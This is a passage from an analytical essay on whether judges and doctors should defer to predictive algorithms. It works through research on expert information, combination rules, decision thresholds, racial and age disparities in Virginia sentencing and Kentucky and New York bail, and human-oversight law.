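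A few dozen cases are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. With 50 past patients, an estimate of 0.2 is compatible with anything from about −0.08 to 0.45, so the best weight for the doctor's judgment could be anywhere from 0.32 down to 0.17, even if the hospital knew both error spreads exactly. A mistake of that size does little damage in this example, since a weight of 0.17 would still cut the squared error by 16 percent. Such mistakes matter more when the true correlation is near 0.67, because the hospital may then give weight to a doctor whose judgment should get none.

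People also differ in how reliable they are. Suppose one doctor's error spread is 1 day, the same as the algorithm's, and another's is 2 days. Each sees half the patients, and each has an error correlation of 0.2 with the algorithm. The best weights for the two doctors are 0.5 and 0.14, which together cut the squared error by 24 percent. A single weight for both cuts it by 17 percent. But separate weights need more past cases per doctor. Tiwari and colleagues used a compromise for their forecasting sources. They started with a shared weight and moved towards each source's own weight as its cases accumulated, reaching the halfway point after 50 cases. A hospital could do the same for its doctors. Even then, a fixed weight does not adjust for a doctor being tired or seeing an unfamiliar disease.

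This arithmetic does not describe a doctor who sees the algorithm's figure and then makes the final decision. To match the formula, the doctor would have to move about three quarters of the way towards the algorithm's answer for every patient, even when they feel sure of their own. Only experiments, such as those with doctors and diagnostic AI, can show how close people come to doing that.

### Testing whether the person has anything to add

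Before choosing a weight, a hospital might want to know whether its doctors have information the algorithm lacks. Comparing accuracy can't answer this. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an artificial example in which an outcome depends on a recorded fact, an unrecorded fact and luck. The algorithm uses the recorded fact perfectly. The expert sees both facts but predicts using only whether each is positive or negative, with some random error. The expert can do much worse than the algorithm while holding information that no algorithm could extract from the records.

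Their test compares cases whose recorded facts are the same. Suppose a doctor admits one such patient and sends another home, and later only one of them gets worse. If the doctor knows nothing beyond the recorded facts, the doctor is equally likely to have admitted either one. The test pairs up as many matching patients as possible, randomly swaps the doctor's decisions within pairs, and counts the errors, repeating this many times. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled versions, the doctor is probably using information that isn't in the records.

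Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the gut. The standard algorithm for these patients, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, adds up points for nine recorded facts, such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and fainting. According to guidelines, patients scoring 0 or 1 can safely go home. The doctors admitted 86 percent of the patients, but only about 42 percent needed urgent treatment for the bleeding, died within 30 days, or came back within 30 days of going home.

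| | Share admitted | Decisions that proved correct | Serious cases admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The guideline rule (the middle row) caught almost as many serious cases as the doctors did and sent home more of the patients who didn't need a bed. If the choice were between the doctors and the rule, there would be a good argument for the rule.

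The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients with the same values on all nine facts. In all but 44 pairs, the doctors had treated both patients alike or both patients had the same outcome, so swapping the two decisions made no difference. In those 44 pairs, the doctors had made the better choice 42 times and the worse one twice. Guessing would have split them about evenly.

This is strong evidence that the doctors had information missing from the nine facts, but a better algorithm might be able to use that information too. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but aren't included in the score. A hospital could record their use and add it to the formula, as Grove and Meehl would recommend, though some patients' records won't list them. The test also assumes that the doctor's decision doesn't affect the outcome, but being in the hospital may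 itself make a patient more likely to get urgent treatment. A separate specialist usually made the treatment decision, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

The test also doesn't identify the patients for whom a doctor's opinion is worth having. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the same patients by the nine facts and got 669 groups, most with only a few people. When they sorted by total score instead, they found that at most score levels, including those just above and below the recommended cutoff for admission, the doctors' decisions still predicted which patients would do badly. But that result applies only to this score.

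Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, work between these extremes. They take a set of feasible algorithms and divide the cases into groups within which none of those algorithms can predict the outcome much better than chance. Within each group, they fit a line that predicts the outcome from the person's judgment. They prove that this method's squared error is lower than that of any algorithm in the set by at least 4 × Cov², apart from a small approximation error, where Cov is the covariance between the person's judgment and the outcome in that group.

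For example, an algorithm gives each of 100 patients a 50 percent risk, and 50 of them get worse. A doctor flags 50 patients, 30 of whom get worse. The covariance between the flags and the outcomes is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.05, so the gain is 4 × 0.05², or 0.01. The hospital predicts 60 percent for the flagged patients and 40 percent for the others, and the mean squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.24. If the flags were unrelated to the outcomes, the fitted line would be flat and the flags would not change the prediction. Human input therefore can't do harm in principle, but in practice it could, because the hospital has to find the groups and fit the lines from limited data.

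Alur, Raghavan and Shah compared three radiologists with eight leading algorithms from a public competition on 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists were about as good as the algorithms at spotting a partly or fully collapsed lung. But all eight algorithms gave a positive answer for 148 patients, nearly 30 percent of the total, and the radiologists could partly tell which of these patients were actually healthy.

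The practical gain there is smaller than it sounds. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 didn't. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106, which makes 107 correct answers against the algorithms' 106. Another radiologist also got 107 right, and the third got 97. Alur and colleagues used a measure of how well a judge tells sick patients from healthy ones, on which an algorithm that gives everybody the same answer scores zero. Their result shows that the radiologists had useful information, but if every mistake counts the same, following them on these patients would hardly have helped.

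The study may understate what radiologists can add, because its radiologists saw only the X-ray, while a doctor on a ward can also examine the patient. It may also overstate what they can add, because a panel of five other radiologists decided the correct answers, so a mistake that radiologists commonly make could count as correct.

### Why combining can backfire

Covariance and squared error concern how good the probabilities are, but a court or a hospital usually has to turn them into a yes or a no. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers every fixed rule for doing this with the probabilities of calibrated predictors, such as averaging, majority voting or following whoever is most confident. It proves that the only rules that can guarantee even matching the accuracy of the worst predictor are those that always follow the same predictor,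 except when another one is completely certain.

An invented example for 60 defendants shows how averaging can go wrong.

| Algorithm's estimate | Judge's estimate | Defendants | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 20 | 19 |
| 70% | 40% | 10 | 2 |
| 40% | 70% | 10 | 2 |
| 40% | 40% | 20 | 10 |

The algorithm and the judge are both calibrated. Each gives 30 people a 70 percent chance of missing court, and 21 of them do. Each gives the other 30 a 40 percent chance, and 12 of them miss it. If the court predicts a miss whenever the estimate is above 50 percent, either one alone is right about 39 of the 60 people. The algorithm and the judge disagree about 20 people, and averaging their estimates gives each of those 20 a 55 percent chance. The court therefore predicts that all 20 will miss, but 16 turn up, and the average is right about only 33 of the 60.

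The averaged probabilities are better than either original set, with a squared error of 0.218 compared with 0.225. Peng and colleagues note that the average of two predictors never has a larger squared error than the worse of the two. Accuracy suffers because of the cutoff, since averaging can move probabilities closer to the truth overall but still leave them on the wrong side of the cutoff in the cases that matter.

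The theorem's proof constructs cases like these for any rule that sometimes departs from each predictor. It therefore shows what can happen in the worst case, but not how often it does. Blattberg and Hoch's managers improved on their models every time, though their test measured the size of errors rather than yes-or-no accuracy.

The exception for certainty resembles Meehl's broken-leg example. A court can safely follow the algorithm and let the judge override it when certain, if the judge is always right when certain. Being 95 percent sure isn't enough, because a judge who is right in 95 percent of the cases where they feel that sure may be right much less often when the algorithm disagrees, and an override only changes the decision when they disagree.

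Peng and colleagues identify two conditions that let combinations succeed elsewhere. The first is independence. In Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, a majority vote is more accurate than a single juror when each juror votes independently and is more likely to be right than wrong. A human-first workflow brings a judge and an algorithm closer to independence but can't guarantee it, because both may rely on the same police file. The second condition is a record of past cases that shows both predictions and the outcome. In the example, a court with such a record would learn that people usually turn up when the judge and the algorithm disagree about them. If the court predicted a miss only when both estimates were high, it would be right about 45 of the 60, better than either alone. To build that record, the court has to collect the judge's estimate before the judge sees the score.

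## The case for leaving the decision with a person

People who think a person should keep the decision can accept everything Meehl claimed about prediction. Their argument holds even if the person's forecast adds nothing to the algorithm's, because a better forecast doesn't settle how much risk is too much or who should answer for the result.

### How much risk is too much

Suppose a court must either detain or release a defendant before trial, and p is the chance that he will offend if he goes free. Let D be the harm of detaining someone who would have caused no trouble, and R the harm of releasing someone who offends. Detaining the defendant does needless harm with probability 1 − p, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × D. The expected harm of releasing him is p × R. Detention does less harm on average when p × R is greater than (1 − p) × D, which rearranges to

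p > D / (D + R)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It depends only on how bad the two mistakes are compared with each other.

Suppose two judges both accept that a defendant's risk is 20 percent. One thinks that releasing an offender is nine times as bad as detaining a harmless person, so R is 9D, the threshold is 10 percent, and the judge detains the defendant. The other thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, so the threshold is 50 percent and the judge releases the defendant. Neither judge has made a prediction error, and a more accurate algorithm would make them agree only if it moved the estimate below 10 percent or above 50 percent.

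The formula can also be used to work out the ratio from the cutoff. A court that asks for cash bail when the risk of a missed hearing is above 35 percent, as in the theft case, is treating a missed hearing as about 1.9 times as bad as needless cash bail. A cutoff of 45 percent implies a ratio of about 1.2, and a cutoff of 20 percent a ratio of 4.

D can also differ from one defendant to the next. If the judge in the theft case thinks cash bail would do this man twice the usual harm because he would lose his job, D doubles while R stays the same. The threshold then rises from 35 percent to 52 percent, above the algorithm's estimate of 40 percent.

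Even the form of the rule involves a moral view, because it treats detention as harmless when the person would have offended. In Albright's model of bail judges, detention harms everyone who goes to jail. On that assumption, and if a decision to detain always puts the person in jail, the threshold becomes D / R. For the judge who thinks R is nine times D, the threshold rises only from 10 percent to 11. But for the judge who thinks the two harms are equal, it rises from 50 percent to 100, so that judge would never detain anyone because of risk alone.

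A judge also needs a probability to compare with the threshold, and many tools don't provide one. Kentucky's tool gives one of three risk levels, and the score that Virginia's courts use at sentencing only ranks defendants. A judge who gets a label or a rank still has to estimate the chance of an offence.

### Young defendants in Virginia

Preventing crime is only one purpose of a criminal sentence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also mention deterrence and retribution, which an algorithm trained to predict reoffending leaves out. The best evidence on how much these omitted purposes matter is Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), a study of felony sentencing in Virginia.

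In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it also set a goal of keeping 25 percent of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. A state commission used the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders to build a risk score that predicted who would get a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. Courts across the state began using it in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who had no violent record and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. If a defendant scored below the cutoff, the cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation, but the judge still chose the sentence.

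Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison added only nine. Courts, however, have often been lenient with people in their teens and early twenties, on the grounds that immaturity makes them less blameworthy. Youth therefore raises the score but lowers the sentence that many judges think is deserved. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, by Stevenson and Slobogin, discusses this problem.

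To find out whether judges used the score, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just above and below the cutoff, who were similar except for the recommendation. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The recommendation therefore affected sentencing, but judges followed it in only 44 percent of the cases where the box was ticked.

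The researchers then measured the tool's overall effect by comparing the two years before it arrived with the two years after. They used defendants who weren't eligible for the score to remove any general trend in sentencing. Eligible defendants were no less likely to go to jail or prison than before, because harsher sentences for high scorers offset the leniency for low scorers. Reconvictions didn't fall either. The 2019 paper estimated a rise of about one percentage point, and the *Online Appendix* (2023) estimates a rise of 0.8 points, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

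Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the score's recommendations. The table shows the change for defendants under 23 relative to older defendants.

| Change for under-23s relative to older defendants | What happened | If judges had always complied |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | up 4 points | up 15 points |
| Length of sentence | up 12% | up 53% |

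The simulated gap is so large because the low-risk label went mostly to older people. They were 15 percentage points more likely to get it than under-23s with the same recommended sentence. Full compliance would have sent many older defendants home and left the young ones in jail. In practice, the same judge gave defendants under 23 sentences about 23 percent shorter than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence.

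The study can't show directly why judges did this. If they underestimated how often young people reoffend, their departures were prediction errors that an algorithm should correct. Stevenson and Doleac think the judges were pursuing a different aim, since treating youth as a reason for leniency is a long-standing practice in sentencing. The version published in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* (Stevenson and Doleac 2024) uses the cautious phrase "suggestive of alternative objectives". Prosecutors also influenced sentences, often through plea bargains, and nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas.

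The judges' leniency toward high scorers probably led to some additional crime, since Stevenson and Doleac found that incarceration reduced reconvictions for up to seven years after sentencing. The amount is hard to estimate because the score was a weak predictor, with an AUC of 0.58. A far more elaborate model that the researchers built from the defendants' full criminal histories and race reached only 0.59.

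If Stevenson and Doleac are right that judges are reluctant to jail young people, a researcher who counts every release of a high-scoring 20-year-old as a failed prediction will underrate the judges' forecasts. Stevenson and Doleac expect the same reluctance to affect bail decisions, where prevention is supposed to be the only reason for detention.

### The same discretion and race

In Virginia, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to get the low-risk label than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. The score didn't include race. The biggest contributors to the gap were previous incarceration, employment, gender and marital status.

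Across the state, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed the difference between Black and white defendants' sentences, although they couldn't rule out a 12 percent relative increase in the length of Black defendants' sentences. The difference grew in the courts that responded most strongly to the low-risk label. Black defendants' higher scores explain part of the increase. Judges were also more willing to overlook a high score when the defendant was white.

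In a more direct comparison in the appendix, Black defendants received sentences about 12 percent longer than those of other defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for a second risk estimate that used race as a predictor, so it is hard to explain as judges noticing a risk that the official score missed.

Other work on the two states supports the same conclusion. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions in which judges who used the tool still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. In an earlier draft of the Kentucky study, Albright (2023) reported that recommendations for lenient bail widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores. The April 2025 version doesn't repeat this finding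 in its abstract or conclusion, so the finding deserves less weight.

Judges' discretion therefore protected young defendants but also let judges treat Black defendants more harshly. The two patterns look alike statistically because in both, judges depart from the score in a consistent direction for one group. Sentencing data can't show which pattern reflects an omitted payoff and which reflects bias, because that distinction depends on a view about which aims are legitimate.

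### Could a legislature set the values once?

Supporters of algorithms can accept that predictions don't settle decisions and still object to leaving the choice to individual judges. A legislature could debate a risk threshold in public, write it down and apply it to everyone. It could set a higher threshold for defendants under 23, and nobody would get a longer sentence for being Black. Voters could see the rule and argue about it, which they can't do when each judge applies an unstated threshold.

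Kentucky came close to doing this. Its risk score ran from 0 to 24, and the 2011 law recommended bail without money for everyone below 14. Albright calculates that a law meant to preserve the judges' existing rate of lenient decisions would have set the cutoff at 4. The legislature evidently thought judges were too harsh, and it expressed that view as a cutoff anyone could check. Virginia made a different kind of public choice in 2013 when it removed socioeconomic factors from its score. Stevenson and Doleac found no resulting change in incarceration, racial disparities or reoffending.

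This works well for considerations that come up repeatedly. More than a quarter of the Virginia defendants eligible for the score were under 23, so a legislature would almost certainly notice them and could decide how much their age should count. It works less well for claims that arise in only one case. A woman might have stolen to pay for her son's funeral, or a man might be the only person available to lift his paralysed wife out of bed. A legislature could add an exemption for carers after hearing about the second case, but the next hardship would be one it hadn't thought of.

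These cases resemble Meehl's broken leg, except that the unusual fact affects what the court ought to do and may have no bearing on what the defendant will do. Desert, meaning what someone deserves for what they did, fits the threshold formula even less well, because D, R and p are all about future harms. Two people with the same risk may have committed the same offence, one under pressure from a violent partner and the other for fun, and many people would think they deserve different sentences. Mercy is further still from the formula, since a judge who shows it gives someone less punishment than they deserve.

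Grove and Meehl's answer to the broken-leg objection, that a person may know a decisive fact the formula leaves out, was to count how often people are right when they depart from the formula. Nobody can keep that count for mercy. If a judge is lenient with a woman who stole to pay for a funeral and she steals again, the judge's prediction was wrong, but leniency may still have been right. This makes the argument for human judgment hard to refute, but it also makes abuses of that judgment hard to detect, because a judge who sympathizes mostly with people like himself can call that mercy too.

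Leaving the decision with a person also makes sentencing less consistent. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan found that Virginia judges varied widely in how they used the risk score and were divided in their attitudes to it. Two defendants with the same hardship might get different sentences depending on the judge, and the one who gets the harsher sentence has a reasonable complaint.

The weight these claims deserve also depends on the type of decision. A criminal sentence is meant partly to give offenders what they deserve, but at a bail hearing the defendant has not been found guilty, and the law has a narrower aim. Albright describes that aim as setting the lowest bail that will ensure court appearance and public safety. Hardship still matters at this stage because it changes D.

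A court could give the algorithm and the judge the parts of the decision that each does better. The algorithm would estimate the risk, a public rule would set the usual threshold, and the judge could move the threshold for a stated hardship. If the judge recorded the hardship before seeing the score, it would be harder to invent one afterwards to justify a decision made for other reasons. This would be a reason for the judge to go first even where the judge's own forecast is worthless.

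### Giving reasons

The other part of the case is accountability. People who lose their liberty or benefits can usually demand a reason and challenge it before another body. A risk score is a poor reason because it is based on how other people with similar records behaved. If the method is secret, the defendant can't check whether the score is right. Stevenson and Slobogin note that many risk tools are secret from both offenders and the authorities who sentence them.

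Publishing the method doesn't guarantee that judges understand it. *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018), by the Prison Policy Initiative, an advocacy group, cites a survey in which only 29 percent of Virginia judges said they were "very familiar" with their risk tool, while 22 percent were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. A judge who doesn't know that youth raises the score may treat a high score as a sign of bad character, and so punish a defendant for being young while believing that youth calls for leniency. This may explain some of the relative increase in young Virginians' sentences.

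Rules can also favour the official recommendation by requiring judges to give reasons only when they depart from it. Kentucky judges had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, though a few words to a court officer over the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. Virginia judges had to justify in writing any sentence that fell outside the guidelines.

*State v. Loomis*, decided by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin in 2016, is the best-known American case on the subject. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Scores in his presentence report rated him a high risk. They came from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose owner keeps its method secret. He got six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of a secret formula and that a score based on data about groups denied him an individualized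 sentence.

The court upheld the sentence but put conditions on the use of such scores. A judge may consider the score but can't use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge must also give reasons that support the sentence without the score, and the sentencing report must warn about the tool's limits. These conditions are easy to satisfy. The trial judge had already said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and nobody could test this because he hadn't recorded a sentence before seeing it. Stevenson and Doleac, citing the case, say courts have done little to restrict such tools.

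Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include some tools for assessing the risk of reoffending, deciding eligibility for public benefits and scoring credit. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, and disregard or override their output. Another article gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role.

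Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as those above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

A person who has the power to override an algorithm may not be able to use that power. A caseworker with a few minutes per file and a manager who asks about every override may approve nearly everything, and still take the blame when a decision goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight* raises the same concern, that agencies and vendors can use the human in the loop to avoid responsibility.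 Whether overseers catch errors is a separate, empirical question, but even an overseer who catches some isn't accountable in any useful sense for a formula and a cutoff that somebody else chose.

### How scores change what judges are blamed for

Blame can also shift from the judge to the score. The most careful evidence is Albright's study of about 131,000 Kentucky bail decisions. Judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before June 2011, when a law began recommending that they require no money from low- and moderate-risk defendants. If the recommendation only passed on information about risk, it should have changed little. Instead, decisions to require no money rose by about 15 percentage points for these defendants, from a base of 31 percent. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

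Part of that increase may have come from information, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. To estimate how often judges had already used it, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The label's effect there was about 80 percent as large before the law as after it, which suggests that judges had been using risk levels in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for the judges who began using risk levels because of the law, she examined the line between moderate and high risk, where the recommendation stops. The recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions there by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points from a base of 16 percent, a rise of 30 to 40 percent for these marginal cases.

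Albright also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, yet the share of lenient decisions for them also rose, by about 15 percentage points from 66 percent.

The threshold formula shows how Albright's explanation, that judges could share the blame with the legislature, might work if D and R stand for how much each mistake harms the judge personally. Suppose a bad release harms the judge nine times as much as a needless detention, which makes the threshold 10 percent. If the legislature takes half the blame for bad releases, R falls to 4.5 times D and the threshold rises to about 18 percent. The judge then starts releasing people whose risk is between 10 and 18 percent, despite having learned nothing new about them.

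Albright says only that her results are "consistent with" this explanation, and others are possible. Some judges may have thought they should defer to elected lawmakers, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. She does cite reports of New York judges saying in court that they released people only because the law forced them to.

In 2001, Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for people with high scores. The score never recommended a shorter sentence, yet people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24 percent. Stevenson and Doleac think a low score gave judges a second opinion to point to if a lenient sentence attracted criticism, and several judges told them so. The researchers call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a criminal who featured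 in political attack ads in the 1980s.

An algorithm's score can also make leniency politically riskier for a judge. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and soon afterwards their decisions returned to normal. Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed, and the paper concludes that this kind of public scrutiny won't make judges use algorithms more effectively.

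These findings are a problem for the third view. If judges worry far more about a bad release than the public interest warrants, making them answer to voters pushes their threshold further from the right one, and a recommendation that reduces the blame they face may improve their decisions. Albright similarly argues that recommendations can bring judges' incentives closer to what policymakers want. But elections are only one way to hold judges accountable. Needless detentions leave no record for voters to react to, but a judge who has to explain the decision to the defendant and an appeal court is more likely to have to defend a needless detention.

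## New York City bail: would a model release better than judges?

A judge who departs from a risk score may be showing mercy, avoiding blame or predicting badly, and these are hard to tell apart in sentencing records. Bad predictions are easier to identify in New York bail decisions, because state law told judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court, while most states also let them consider public safety. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examines whether a model could predict court appearance better than the judges did.

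### The data and the model

The records cover 1,460,462 New York City cases from November 2008 to November 2013. Many needed no bail decision, because police let the person go with a ticket to appear later or the case ended at the first hearing. Excluding those cases left 758,027. Judges released just under three quarters of these defendants, and about 15 percent of those released missed a court date. The researchers set aside 203,338 cases for a final check and built and tested the model on the rest.

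The model consists of gradient boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts defendants with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have missed court before, and assigns each resulting group a risk. Boosting adds many small trees together, fitting each new one to the errors of the earlier ones. The model can therefore capture combinations of factors that a checklist misses, for example if an old missed court date matters more for a 20-year-old than for a 50-year-old.

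The model built by Kleinberg and colleagues used the current charge, the criminal record (including earlier missed court dates) and age, but not race, ethnicity or gender. The judge had the same facts, and could also see the defendant and hear the lawyers. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for the outcome, so its headline "crime" figures for New York refer to missed court dates.

### What lenient judges reveal

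Nobody knows whether jailed defendants would have come to court if released, a problem called selective labels. New York's court schedule helps because judges rotate through shifts, so whether a defendant gets a lenient or strict judge is largely luck. The researchers compared judges who worked in the same courthouse at similar times and sorted them into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released about 83 percent of defendants.

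Suppose lenient judges release 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 miss court. Stricter judges release 80 of a similar 100, and 15 miss court. A researcher can take the 90 whom the lenient judges released and remove the ten with the highest risk scores. If six of those ten missed court, then 12 of the remaining 80 did, three fewer than under the stricter judges. The researcher doesn't have to guess whether jailed defendants would have missed court, because the lenient judges released all 90.

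When Kleinberg and colleagues did this with the real caseloads, the model could match the stricter judges' reduction in missed court dates while jailing only 48 percent as many additional people. If it jailed as many additional people as those judges did, the reduction would be about 76 percent larger.

This is strong evidence that the model was better at choosing whom else to jail. But it doesn't compare the model alone with judges alone, because the lenient judges had already jailed some defendants, perhaps using information that the model lacked. Under the rule being tested, either a lenient judge or the model can send someone to jail.

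### The size of the gains

The paper's best-known figures come from a larger simulation in which the model ranks all the defendants and the court jails those with the highest risk. At the judges' own release rate, missed court dates fall by up to 24.7 percent. Alternatively, the court could jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. For every 1,000 defendants, this works out roughly as follows:

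| Rule | Jailed | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' decisions | 264 | 113 |
| Model, same number jailed | 264 | 85 |
| Model, same number of missed court dates | 153 | 113 |

These figures depend on guesses about how people the judges jailed would have behaved if released, which the researchers estimated from released defendants with similar records. If the judges jailed them for good reasons that the records don't show, the true gains are smaller. Suppose the model's rule swapped 140 of the 264 jailed people for 140 whom the judges had released. The gain of 28 missed court dates would disappear only if the 140 newly released people missed court about 20 percentage points more often than their records suggest. The judges would need a lot of information beyond the records for that to happen, but it is possible.

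Judges may also care about outcomes they are legally required to ignore, a problem called omitted payoffs. For example, a judge might knowingly release someone who often forgets court dates but has never hurt anyone. If that explained the results, a model trained only on missed court dates should do badly on violence. But Kleinberg and colleagues found that their rule reduced every category of crime they examined, including violent crime. In a simulation with felony cases from 40 large urban U.S. counties, they found a smaller gain, an 18.8 percent reduction in crime at the same release rate.

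### Race

As the paper also says, a court could get these gains while reducing racial disparities, but the reduction doesn't happen automatically. The table shows who would be in jail under different versions of the rule, each with the same overall release rate as the judges.

| Rule | Black share of those jailed | Black and Hispanic share of those jailed | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|---|
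| Judges' decisions | 57% | 89% | – |
| Model's ranking alone | 60% | 90% | 25% |
| Model, keeping the judges' racial mix | 57% | 89% | 25% |
| Model, same release rate for every group | 49% | 82% | 23% |

Releasing people by the model's ranking alone slightly raises the Black share of the jail population, even though race isn't an input. Releasing every racial group at the same rate removes the disparity and reduces the gain by less than two percentage points. But the court would then need to set a separate cutoff for each group, which could face a legal challenge.

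The judges' own decisions are a poor standard of fairness. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) also uses the chance assignment of defendants to judges, here to estimate the average risk of white and Black defendants in New York City. It attributes about two thirds of the gap in release rates between the two groups to the disparate impact of judges' decisions and only about a third to differences in risk.

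### Where the judges went wrong

Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1 percent. Of those released, 56.3 percent missed court and 62.7 percent were rearrested. The judges may still have released the safer half of this group, since nobody knows how the jailed half would have behaved. But if the judges had recognised how risky these people were, it is very unlikely that they would have released them while jailing others with much cleaner records.

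Kleinberg and colleagues found that the extra people whom stricter judges jailed came from across the whole range of predicted risk. If all judges ranked defendants in the same order and differed only in how much risk they tolerated, those extra people would have been the riskiest of the defendants whom lenient judges released. So a city that simply told its judges to be stricter would jail many people who would have come to court anyway.

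### A model that copies the judges

Judges may treat people with the same record differently because of private information, such as a relative's promise in court to bring the defendant back, or because of noise. To find out which matters more, the researchers trained a second model to predict whether a judge would jail a defendant, using no data on who missed court. A simulated court that jailed the people this model rated most likely to be jailed did better than the judges themselves, which suggests that noise matters more.

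This repeats Goldberg's experiment with clinicians, but with real decisions by judges who had met the defendants, so the copy lacked everything the judges learned in the courtroom. The copy still did better, which means that when judges departed from their usual response to a record, the noise in their decisions outweighed the value of that information on balance.

The judges may still have had a small amount of useful private information, hidden by a larger amount of noise. The model trained to copy them also learned from many judges at once, so releasing people by its ranking is similar to letting all the city's judges vote on every case. Some of its advantage may come from cancelling out differences between judges, which is little evidence about whether any one judge saw something useful in the courtroom. The judges also recorded only their decisions, not probabilities, so we can't tell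 from the data whether a weighted average of a judge's estimate and the model's would beat the model alone.

### Could anything justify the judges' decisions?

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, took a more cautious approach to the same New York data. He asked whether a judge's decisions could be consistent with accurate predictions under any preferences and any private information, rather than estimating what jailed defendants would have done if released. If they could not, the judge must be making systematic mistakes about risk.

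Suppose a strict judge sees 100 older defendants with very clean records and jails 20 of them, and six of the 80 released miss court. More lenient judges see 100 similar defendants and jail only five, and seven of the 95 released miss court. If the lenient judges had released everyone, between 7 and 12 would have missed court. Because chance decides which judge a defendant gets, the same range applies to the strict judge's defendants. Six of the people that judge released missed court, so between one and six of the 20 jailed would have missed it too, which is at most 30 percent.

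Suppose the same judge also releases some older defendants with very bad records, and 45 percent of them miss court. A judge who predicts accurately releases people below some threshold of risk and jails people above it. The threshold must be at least 45 percent to release the older group, but no more than 30 percent to jail the other group. No threshold satisfies both conditions, whatever the judge learned in the courtroom, because 45 percent is the rate at which the released group actually missed court and 30 percent is the highest rate at which the jailed group could have.

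*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024), a report on the same research, describes the test. It covered the 25 judges with the most cases, who each heard at least 5,000. The researchers sorted defendants into ten levels of predicted risk and let each judge have different thresholds for different groups. Separate versions of the test defined these groups by race, by race and age, or by race and whether the charge was a felony. In the version that includes age, a judge who is lenient with young people doesn't fail for that reason.

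At least five of the 25 judges (20 percent) made decisions that no threshold could explain. They underreacted to risk, treating people with very different chances of missing court too much alike. This matches what Kleinberg and colleagues found at the top of the risk range.

The figure of 20 percent is a minimum, because the test allows for any private information the judges might have had, so a judge who predicts badly may still pass. But the test can also wrongly flag a judge who predicts well, because it assumes that facts outside the chosen groups affect only the judge's prediction and not how much harm the judge thinks jail would do. Rambachan and Ludwig mention family circumstances as a possible problem. A mother with three small children and no childcare may be more likely to miss court, but jailing her would also do more harm. A judge who released her despite the risk would have a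 good reason, but the test could count the decision as a mistake. Rambachan and Ludwig therefore present their result as a joint test of the judges' predictions and this assumption.

### Replace all the judges, or only some decisions?

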